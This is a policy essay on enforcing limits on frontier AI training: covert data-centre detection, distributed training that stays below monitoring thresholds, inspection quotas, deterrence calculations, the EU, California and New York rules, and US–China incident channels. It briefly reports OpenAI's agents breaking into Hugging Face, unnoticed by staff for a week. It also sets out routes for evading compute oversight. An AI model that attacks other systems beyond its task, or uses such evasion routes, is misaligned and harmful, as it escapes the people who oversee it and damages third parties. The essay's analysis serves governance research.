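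Money isn't the main obstacle. Paying 520 people $400,000 each, to match the salaries Karpf mentions, would cost $208 million a year. The same sum would buy 6,700 H100 chips at about $31,000 each, less than half a percent of OpenAI's fleet. Evaluators also need computing power. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident used $400,000 worth of model credits, which OpenAI paid for. One such inquiry a year at each of forty developers would cost $16 million. An authority could collect all of this from developers as a compulsory fee, as bank supervisors do, so that no company could cut off the funds for an investigation into itself.

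Finding qualified people is the harder problem. METR and Apollo each have six people on their main assignments, and covering forty developers would take at least 170. Anyone qualified could also work for a developer. An overseer could train auditors for the routine parts of VCAD, such as matching logs to invoices, much faster than it could train people to judge whether a safety test was honest. It could then send its few experts to the largest developers and to any others where routine checks had found something odd. The drawback is that a small developer with a clever method would get less attention than it should.

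Standards would also differ. The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI already differ over access, duration and what evaluators may publish. If forty developers negotiated separately, each could choose the evaluator that asked for the least. Transluce will report its working conditions against AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions, which would at least let readers compare agreements. According to Stan, California's bill SB 813 aims to have independent verifiers certified by 2028. Certification would keep out the least competent evaluators, but developers could still choose lenient ones unless an authority assigned them.

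Having one organisation audit several developers would make standards more consistent. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff can recognise at one company a problem they have seen at the other. But they also learn secrets that each company would like to know about the other, so the more developers an evaluator covers, the more reason each has to restrict its access.

Companies abroad may not let evaluators in at all. METR's list of past assessments includes three from 2025 on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, all marked as done without the company's involvement. Tests of public weights could not have shown METR what either developer was training next, or how it was using its chips.

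## Finding undeclared sites

Network taps, power sensors and embedded evaluators work only at sites the overseer already knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and concludes that enforcement would fail first in the search for hidden chips. An overseer can monitor known chips no matter how low the compute threshold is, and can track new chips from the few factories that make them. But small hidden sites are harder to find than large ones because they give fewer signs and resemble a larger number of ordinary buildings.

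A working chip inventory would limit the search. If the overseer recorded every new chip from the factory onwards, nobody could add to a hidden stock, and the overseer would have to find only the chips that owners held back when the agreement began. With today's records, hidden stocks could keep growing, so the overseer would have to keep searching.

### What an overseer can look for

| Method | What it can reveal | Size of site | How soon |
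|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction and cooling equipment | Above about 10 megawatts | During construction, often months before the chips run |
| Thermal images | Steady heat, day and night | Large sites; the minimum is unknown | Days or weeks after the chips start running |
| Electricity records | A large load that hardly varies | About 10 megawatts, with many look-alikes | At the request for a grid connection, or the next meter reading |
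| Customs and trade data | Buyers and routes of chip shipments | Any size, but no location | Weeks to months after a shipment |
| Chip inventory | Chips that no owner has declared | A total only | At each update, every 90 days in MIRI's draft treaty |
| Intelligence and insiders | Location, owner and purpose | Any size, though small sites have fewer insiders | Unpredictable, from days to years |

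The times are rough estimates based on how often each kind of data arrives. No published trial has tested them against an owner who was trying to hide a site.

Satellite images can reveal undeclared data centres because AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment has to stand outside the building or on its roof. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling, counts the units and their fans, and estimates the site's power from them. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this method works down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. That many chips fit into about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large chillers, and only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. The cooling equipment of a one-megawatt site resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a site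 of 0.1 megawatts can't be distinguished from other buildings from the outside.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin and comes mainly from one image classifier, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but for now 10 megawatts is a useful benchmark for what the public can find. Serious violations are possible within that limit. Running for 90 days at 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the European threshold. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP today takes about 20 megawatts over the same period. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, then less than five months from now a developer could get the same result with 10 megawatts.

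It is also hard to tell from images what a building is for. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to map Huawei's campus at Horinger and estimated that it has up to 286 megawatts of IT power for AI. But they relied on Huawei's own documents about its servers to work out that much of the campus was for AI, and the owner of a covert site would not publish such documents.

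Thermal images can also help identify data centres, because a data centre stays at nearly the same temperature day and night while most offices cool down after work. But the images help only once the chips are running, and many factories also run around the clock.

Electricity records have a similar weakness. A utility will notice a customer that draws 10 megawatts continuously, but smelters, paper mills, chip plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites economists who compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to check whether the official figures were too high, and suggests that analysts could look for undeclared data centres in a similar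 way. To get the data, foreign overseers would need either the local utility's cooperation or spies.

Customs data can reveal much smaller quantities, since a declaration for ten servers records the same details as one for a thousand. Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records in *Covert Compute*, a report for the research organisation C4ADS, to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reached Chinese users, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. This kind of work gives investigators the names of buyers and middlemen, but a company's chips are often far from its registered address. It also misses chips that never cross a border, such as those made and used within China.

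Informants can reveal sites that technical monitoring misses. In August 2002, an Iranian exile group publicly named the uranium enrichment plant under construction at Natanz, before international inspectors had visited it. Governments can encourage insiders to come forward by offering money and legal protection. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information, and Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people received $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch. But such schemes work poorly where staff can't safely contact a foreign authority. Military projects are especially hard to see from outside. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assigns 45,000 H100-equivalents to a category that covers government surveillance, military-related work and industrial systems. It calls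 this its least certain figure because military AI leaves "essentially no public trace".

### How much compute a covert project could hold

The most detailed public estimate is in *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for its proposed agreement. In *Plan A*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. The scenario is mainly a recommendation, not a forecast that governments will do this, but it includes predictions of what would happen if they did.

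The Plan A scenario estimates that China could secretly hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% range) when the agreement begins, without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year in advance, and that China is as competent at diverting them as the United States is at carrying out the plan. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the scenario, gives a corresponding figure of 98.5% for the share of existing chips that the two countries could track down.

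In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so these small shares amount to between 200,000 and 2.8 million. The upper figure is well above what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The scenario's covert project has around 500,000. Roughly half of the world's chips would be doing AI research, so the open projects together would have about 200 times as much research compute as the covert one.

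The authors therefore expect the covert project to progress slowly. According to Astral Codex Ten, they calculate that a state using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and they think someone would very probably discover a project of that size in the meantime. Their plan would let the open projects advance mainly by adding chips, and would restrict better algorithms, because a covert project can copy algorithms but not chips.

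The estimate of a decade is less certain than the estimate of 98.5%. Researchers on a covert project could rediscover the restricted algorithms. The scenario was also published in July 2026, months before Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its new models had needed. But a project with a two-hundredth of the world's research compute would struggle to discover methods that everyone else had missed, though it could more easily copy methods that had leaked.

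Other estimates suggest that more chips could be missing. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, without naming owners, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace much of this remainder, which would leave about a million chips, or 5% of the total, unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, because one party would have to hold all the missing chips in one place to reach it.

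Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 4% of the world's stock at the time and a third of all the compute in China. Court documents and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000, or 1.9% of the world's stock, which is more than the top of the Plan A range.

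Both figures can be right, because a smuggled chip is missing from American export records but could still appear in a future register. China could declare its smuggled chips when it joined an agreement, particularly if it faced no penalty for doing so. Such an amnesty would reward past smuggling, but it might do more to reduce the number of hidden chips than years of searching.

### Training spread over many sites

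Chips in an ordinary training run exchange results after every step, so developers put them close together and connect them with fast cables. Newer methods need much less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then sends the others a compressed summary of its changes, and the software averages the changes from all the sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a paper for MIRI, reports that such methods could in theory work with connections of less than 100 megabits per second, about 4,000 times slower than those inside a modern data centre.

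Developers can have legitimate reasons to spread training across many sites. There may be no single place with enough electricity for their next model, and universities could jointly train a model that none of them could afford alone. But many small sites may add up to a large training run while each stays too small for an overseer to detect from satellite images or power records. Rahman's model suggests that a determined developer with enough money could exceed existing compute thresholds this way. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns of a similar problem with inference, where many small deployments might together match a large one.

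Practice is far behind the theory. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest training run of this type up to March. Participants who did not have to trust one another trained a model over ordinary internet connections, compressing their updates more than 146-fold. The model has 72.7 billion weights, and Rahman estimates that its training took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about half the level that MIRI's draft treaty would ban, a two-hundredth of California's threshold and a two-thousandth of Epoch's highest estimate for any model. The model performed as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023.

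*Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (October 2026) lists practical obstacles that remain. Long-distance networks are slow and unreliable, and the institutions that own the chips use firewalls and incompatible software that no single operator controls. Rahman's conclusions about larger runs are also extrapolated. The underlying experiments used at most 16 copies of a model with at most 16 billion weights, and Rahman extends the results to as many as 250 times more copies. Training becomes less efficient as copies multiply, so a developer would need more chips in total, and a good chip register would be more likely to reveal them.

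Spreading training across many sites also gives investigators more chances to find one. If each of 100 sites has a 1% chance of discovery in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is found that year is 63%. But an inspector who found one modest room of chips might not be able to prove that it belonged to a larger project. Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic is unlikely to work and favours chip tracking, whistleblower programmes, ordinary intelligence work, and registration rules that count a cluster's memory as well as its speed. As training spreads out, overseers would have to rely less on satellites and more on sales records and human sources.

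### Why most alarms would be false

A search method can be accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because covert sites are rare. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate sites, of which two are covert, and a test flags 90% of covert sites but also 5% of innocent ones. The expected results are:

covert sites flagged = 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

innocent sites flagged = 998 × 0.05 = 49.9

The test flags about 52 sites, of which about two are covert, so any one flagged site has only a 3.5% chance of being covert. The overseer also can't tell from the total whether any covert sites exist, because the test would still flag about 50 sites if there were none, and chance alone would often move that number up or down by seven.

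A thousand candidates is a realistic number for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably left out many in China. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. With that many candidates, the test would wrongly flag 500 to 1,500 sites while looking for the same two. Each new AI developer, even a completely honest one, also makes the search a little harder because its sites add to the list of candidates.

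Combining tests can greatly reduce false alarms. If the overseer applies a second test of the same quality to the 52 flagged sites, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, about four flags remain, including on average 1.6 of the two covert sites. However, the chance of detecting each covert site falls from 90% to 81%. In practice, the errors would often be related. A cryptocurrency mine has large cooling equipment and a steady electrical load, so a satellite test and a power test would probably both flag it. Combining satellite images with customs records would work better.

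Inspectors eventually have to visit suspected sites. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls on-site inspections effective but labour-intensive and costly, and suggests reserving them for high-risk cases. Video inspections are cheaper, but a site's owner can stage them more easily. With 52 sites to inspect, persuading governments to admit foreign inspectors to 50 innocent ones, some of which may hold commercial or military secrets, would be harder than finding staff. A team of two spending a week at each site could visit all 52 in a year.

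### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how many on-site inspections a ban on all nuclear tests should allow. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each suspicious tremor might require a visit. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, rather than seismological findings. Inspections also gave the other side an opportunity to spy.

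The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never reached a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspections, and both countries continued testing underground for more than 25 years.

To see what such quotas would achieve, suppose exactly two of the 52 flagged sites are covert and inspectors choose sites at random, without visiting any twice.

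| Inspections | Chance of visiting at least one covert site |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11% |
| 7 | 25% |
| 15 | 50% |
| 36 | 91% |

Seven inspections a year would be more than twice as likely as three to find a violation, so the difference the negotiators argued over mattered, but neither number would find most violations within a year. At seven a year, inspectors would need just over five years to have a 90% chance of finding one, while a training run can finish in three months. If a second test had reduced the list to four sites, two of them covert, three inspections would be certain to include a covert one. Better detection from a distance could therefore make a small quota acceptable to both sides.

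Daley doubts that improvements will be so simple. He draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access needed to prove compliance can also expose weaknesses to an enemy. He thinks AI makes this worse because better analysis lets inspectors infer more secrets from whatever they see, as well as detect more violations. A host government might respond by allowing fewer visits, while opponents of the agreement at home could point to the remaining doubt and demand more.

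This could lead an AI agreement to the same compromise as in 1963. Negotiators might limit only the large sites that satellites can find and exempt small ones because checking them would require too many visits. Such an agreement would be worth having while frontier models need large sites, but it would give developers a reason to move their work to small sites that nobody checks.

### What nuclear safeguards can lend

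The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools for possible use with AI. The agency compares what a state declares with what inspectors find and with outside information such as news and satellite images, so a state that wants to hide something has to make all three agree.

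Krawec found that an overseer could copy the agency's system for monitoring open sources almost immediately. The system searches news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media twice a day and labels each item by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard the items, which takes each of them five minutes to an hour a day. Independent researchers could build a public version for AI without anyone's permission, though it would be incomplete. Krawec rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible, because it depends on developers' goodwill. A full list of the hardware at each site, modelled on the agency's inventories of nuclear material, would need an authority with the power to demand it.

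After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) discovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq that years of routine inspections at declared sites had missed. In 1997, the agency's members responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it, including to undeclared sites. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic traces of nuclear material. In 2003, they found particles of highly enriched uranium this way at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, even though Iran had extensively renovated the building.

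Arriving late is a bigger problem for AI inspectors than for nuclear inspectors, because software doesn't leave the kind of residue that nuclear material does. Once a training run has finished, an inspector can count the chips but has to rely on stored files, logs and staff for evidence of what the chips did.

Chips also have far more civilian uses than weapons-grade uranium. An undeclared stock of highly enriched uranium is alarming in itself because there are few innocent reasons to own it, whereas ten thousand undeclared chips might belong to a film studio, a weather service or a company that failed to file its paperwork. Finding the chips proves that someone broke the registration rule, but not that anyone trained a forbidden model.

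Nuclear inspectors also have a stable target. The agency plans its work around fixed amounts, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, and it aims to detect within a month any diversion of material ready for use in a weapon. The amount of compute that matters, by contrast, could fall 36-fold in two years if algorithms kept improving at the recent rate. Inspectors who began by looking for 10-megawatt sites would then have to look for sites of about 0.3 megawatts, which number at least in the thousands and which satellites cannot pick out.

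## Responding when a developer breaks the rule

An overseer that discovers a forbidden training run still has to stop it or punish the developer heavily enough to deter others. How heavy the punishment must be depends on how much a developer could gain and how likely the overseer is to catch it.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a developer gains G by breaking a rule. The overseer catches it with probability q, and it then loses the gain and pays a penalty P. On average, cheating earns the developer

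(1 − q) × G − q × P

Cheating doesn't pay when this is zero or less, which means

q ≥ G ÷ (G + P)

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker made this kind of calculation the basis of the modern study of deterrence. To apply it to AI, suppose, for illustration only, that reaching the market a few months early is worth $10 billion to a developer.

| Penalty | Detection needed if the cheat loses its gain | Detection needed if it keeps the gain |
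|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 99.99% | No rate is high enough |
| $1.5 billion | 87% | No rate is high enough |
| $10 billion | 50% | 100% |
| $90 billion | 10% | 11% |

In the last column the condition becomes q ≥ G ÷ P, so a fine smaller than the gain never deters anyone. This case matters because the gain from training a model is hard to take back. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures. An overseer could order a developer to delete a forbidden model, but the researchers would still know how they had made it.

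The required penalty also grows when the overseer spreads its checks over more developers. If it splits 3,000 reruns among three developers, it has a 63% chance of catching one that falsified 0.1% of its records, so a penalty of $5.8 billion is enough. If it splits them among thirty, the chance of catching it is just under 10%, and the penalty has to rise to about $95 billion.

Few companies could pay such a large fine. A start-up with assets of $2 billion can't lose more than that, whatever the law says, so the overseer would need an 83% chance of catching it to deter it. Many new developers will be in this position as the field grows. An authority could make them buy insurance or deposit money in advance, though either would favour companies that are already rich.

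The formula's most serious omission is harm to everyone else. If a forbidden run had a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $100 billion, ten times the developer's gain. No fine could repair damage on that scale or bring back people who had died. For the worst risks, an overseer therefore has to prevent or interrupt the run, rather than rely on punishing the developer afterwards.

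The formula also assumes that the developer chose to break the rule. OpenAI did not decide to attack Hugging Face, and a bigger fine would have helped only by making its managers more careful beforehand. A fine also won't deter a founder who believes that only his own company can build AI safely. Finally, q is the chance that the overseer both detects the breach and successfully enforces the penalty. If only 60% of cases survive legal challenge, a q of 50% requires detecting 83% of breaches.

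### The powers that exist in December 2026

| Instrument | Status | Main duties | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Documentation; for the most capable models, risk assessment and incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
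| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, outside auditors, review by the board | None stated |

The European Union's powers are the strongest. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for a year. Its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, order a company to correct a problem, and impose fines, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). It can also have a model taken off the market. The office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI companies. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according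 to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

For a developer with annual sales of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. On the figures above, that fine deters cheating only if the office catches 87% of cheats and also takes away their gains. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. That is less than one person for each of forty developers. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post.

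The office can keep a model out of Europe, but that doesn't stop a developer in California or Hangzhou from training the model and using it for its own research. European enforcement can also be slow. Under a different digital law, the Commission opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it in December 2025. A developer could have completed eight 90-day training runs in that time.

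The American state laws have much smaller penalties. Only California's attorney general can seek the $1 million, and only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature first passed a version with fines of up to $10 million, and $30 million for later violations, but the governor negotiated them down. Neither law limits how large or capable a model may be. A company breaks them by failing to publish its plans, ignoring its own framework or hiding an incident, so a developer could legally carry out a dangerous run if it had described the run honestly. The laws are best seen as a way to get information, and even a small fine can help with that if companies dislike the publicity of a court case.

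### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page Accord with President Trump. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump compared the Accord to a constitution, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to "police yourselves".

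The original text had no dates, but the White House announced some after a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board review is softer. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same January date. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to complete any of their work.

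A company that misses these deadlines faces no stated consequence. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that after Trump called the Accord "morally binding", his adviser David Sacks said that security laws would punish companies that neglected the problem. Safety advocates answered that such laws apply only after the damage is done. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency instead of the companies' own leaders. The government can't respond to findings it doesn't receive, so his change would do more than any of the new deadlines, and it would cost little.

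The Accord also leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which rent chips to other developers. Of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, only Google and Meta signed. The Accord could still lead to binding rules. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) says the White House is considering whether to give it legal force, and a company that has already hired an auditor and written its standards will find it harder to argue that a law requiring both is impractical.

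### What Amodei wants added

The most detailed proposal from inside the industry comes from Amodei, whose company would have to obey it. The three steps in his September 2026 plan are embedded evaluators, common safety standards and limits among companies in democracies, and an agreement with authoritarian governments. These steps can overlap or change order. He wants governments to make every frontier company admit evaluators. He accepts that some coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree.

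In November he turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei names five principles:

1. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. They would have to test their models and submit to audits.
3. They would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement.
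5. The law would provide for pacing the frontier as a whole.

The speed limit is the newest idea and probably the easiest to enforce. A company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post, that Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. Auditors could compare the date a model was finished with the date of the first research job that used it. The longer wait would also give a regulator two or three months to examine the model before the company could use it to speed up its research. The EU's AI Office took three weeks just to send its first questions, so a 14-day wait would leave a similar authority almost no time to act.

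Amodei's proposed rules would be law, so they would not depend on every company's goodwill. Congress would have to pass them first, and Parekh notes in a second post that Democrats take control of both houses in January. He describes the idea as a federal floor that states could build on.

Karpf objects to letting the industry shape its own rules at all. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race that its chief executive proposes to slow, so it has reasons to like rules that keep every company in its current position. Legislators therefore have good reason to write the details themselves and to ask who benefits from each. But his objection doesn't show that the rules are wrong, and a leader also gives something up by slowing down. Deciding what to do about a company that ignores the speed limit is harder, because a $1 million fine for skipping the required wait would deter nobody.

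### Which responses work in time

To interrupt a training run, the overseer has to detect it, decide what to do and make the decision take effect before the run ends:

time to detect + time to decide + time to take effect < length of the run

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 90 days on 16,000 H100s. If sampled reruns take a month to reveal it, the overseer has 60 days left to act. But a developer with 160,000 chips, less than a tenth of OpenAI's fleet, could finish the same run in about nine days if the larger cluster worked as efficiently. To respond before that run finished, the overseer would need automatic monitoring and a response decided in advance.

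The next table ranks the possible responses by how well they could stop a run in progress. The times are rough estimates.

| Rank | Response | Time to take effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cutting off cloud services | Hours to days | Doesn't reach developers that own their chips |
| 2 | Court-ordered halt | Days to weeks | Needs a law that forbids the run |
| 3 | Loss of licence | Weeks to months | The United States doesn't license AI developers |
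| 4 | Personal liability | Months to years | Prosecutors must prove what an executive knew |
| 5 | Fines | One year to several | A rich company can treat them as a cost |
| 6 | Publicity | Days | Stops a run only if the company cares |

The first step is to cut off the developer's cloud services, because the owner of the machines can do this remotely. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a few cloud companies could stop either of them within a day. The cloud companies would be reluctant to do so, since the developers are their customers and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in them. An overseer would therefore need the legal power to order it. The order should cover only the training clusters, because cutting off a whole company would disconnect everyone who relies on its models, including hospitals and other businesses.

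Google, Meta and SpaceX own many of the chips they use. The overseer could send inspectors to switch off one of their clusters or, more crudely, have its electricity cut. Blocking a developer from buying new chips works much more slowly. If its rivals' fleets keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will be only about 26% larger after three months. The block will not stop the current run, but after a year the developer will be badly behind, so the threat may still deter a company that plans ahead.

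An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day of the request, without hearing the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days and can normally be extended once for the same period, so it could cover nearly a third of a 90-day training run. But the judge must first believe that the developer has probably broken a law, so stopping a run for being too large would require a law that limits the size of runs. Requiring developers to hold a licence would solve this problem, because any training without one would be unlawful.

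Personal liability ranks low for speed but may be the best deterrent of the six. Under the law that Congress passed after Enron's collapse, an executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report can go to prison for up to 20 years. Unlike a fine, the company can't take on that penalty for the executive. If a developer's chief executive had to sign each compute disclosure on the same terms, he or she would risk years in prison for only a fraction of the company's gain from cheating, which might be $10 billion. Executives might avoid learning what their teams were doing, so the law would have to punish negligence as well as lies.

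Publicity is fast and inexpensive, and it has worked before. OpenAI dropped its rule against criticism by former employees after a single press report. In a September poll cited by The Straits Times, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, so a well-known company has a reputation to protect. Publicity puts much less pressure on a developer that sells to a government or hides its work altogether.

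### When the developer is in another country

All six responses depend on some government with authority over the developer, its staff or its chips. No international court can order a developer to stop. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and it cannot enforce its judgments. In 1986 it ruled against the United States over attacks on Nicaragua. The United States refused to comply and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to do so. China also has a veto, so the council could not act against either of the two countries whose companies run most of the world's AI cloud regions.

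An international agreement would therefore rely on each government to punish its own developers, and other governments would have reason to doubt that this would happen. In China, regulators answer to the same leadership that wants its AI companies to succeed, and local officials value the investment those companies bring. During a campaign against air pollution that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories. This changed when the central government sent its own inspectors. That is mildly encouraging, because a central government that wants compliance can get it. But because power is so centralised, nobody in China could enforce the agreement if the central government no longer wanted it enforced.

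Chinese officials could raise doubts about the United States in turn. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. A foreign negotiator would ask whether the government would protect OpenAI, though the donation doesn't show that it would.

One government can try to make another comply through sanctions, such as export bans, tariffs or frozen assets, but these are slow to impose. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006, more than four years after the Natanz plant was exposed. An agreement could save time by listing the sanctions in advance, so that a finding of non-compliance triggered them without a new negotiation. Even then, a government that thought advanced AI would decide its security might accept years of economic harm. In the deterrence formula, its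 G would be far larger than any company's.

A government could also leave the agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice. In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two suspicious waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and gave notice in March. It suspended its withdrawal a day before the notice expired, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Three months is long enough for a large training run. A government could prepare its data and code under the agreement, give notice, and have a trained model soon after the inspectors left. A year's notice, with monitoring until the last day, would give the other members time to respond, although they could not force a departing government to honour it.

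### The US–China incident channel

The two governments have at least agreed to warn each other. During President Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' statements, which match except that the American one says "super intelligence" where the Chinese one says AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) reports that a working group of the two armed forces met in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

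Neither the U.S. nor China has said publicly who would staff the AI channel, which incidents would qualify or what should follow a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). EconoTimes cites a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article by Christopher LaRoche, who warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the two sides could start by exchanging limited technical information without revealing secrets.

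Staffing may decide whether the channel works. In January 1995, Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews who saw the rocket rise. They reported a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the rocket fell harmlessly into the sea.

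A government can also tell other governments only what it knows. OpenAI's staff did not realise that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. If the agents had attacked a Chinese cloud company instead, the Chinese government would have seen hundreds of coordinated programs attacking from American servers, and the US government could not have explained them for at least a week. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A channel between nuclear powers requires developers to report to their own governments within hours.

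The channel is for accidents, and neither side has agreed to use it for accusations of cheating. It could also help with suspected cheating, since a government that sees something odd can ask about it privately before going to the press, although asking reveals what that government can detect.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Without a court or a reliable treaty, governments might fall back on threats. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states already restrain one another in this way, or soon will. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state would not try to gain a decisive lead in AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin by spying, then corrupt training runs with covert cyberattacks, then attack power supplies or cooling more openly, and as a last resort bomb data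 centres. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, also includes a threat of mutual destruction of compute.

The idea's advantage is that it doesn't require trust, a common court or the target's consent, and a cyberattack could take effect faster than any sanction. Large data centres are also easy targets, because their locations are known and they need enormous amounts of power and cooling.

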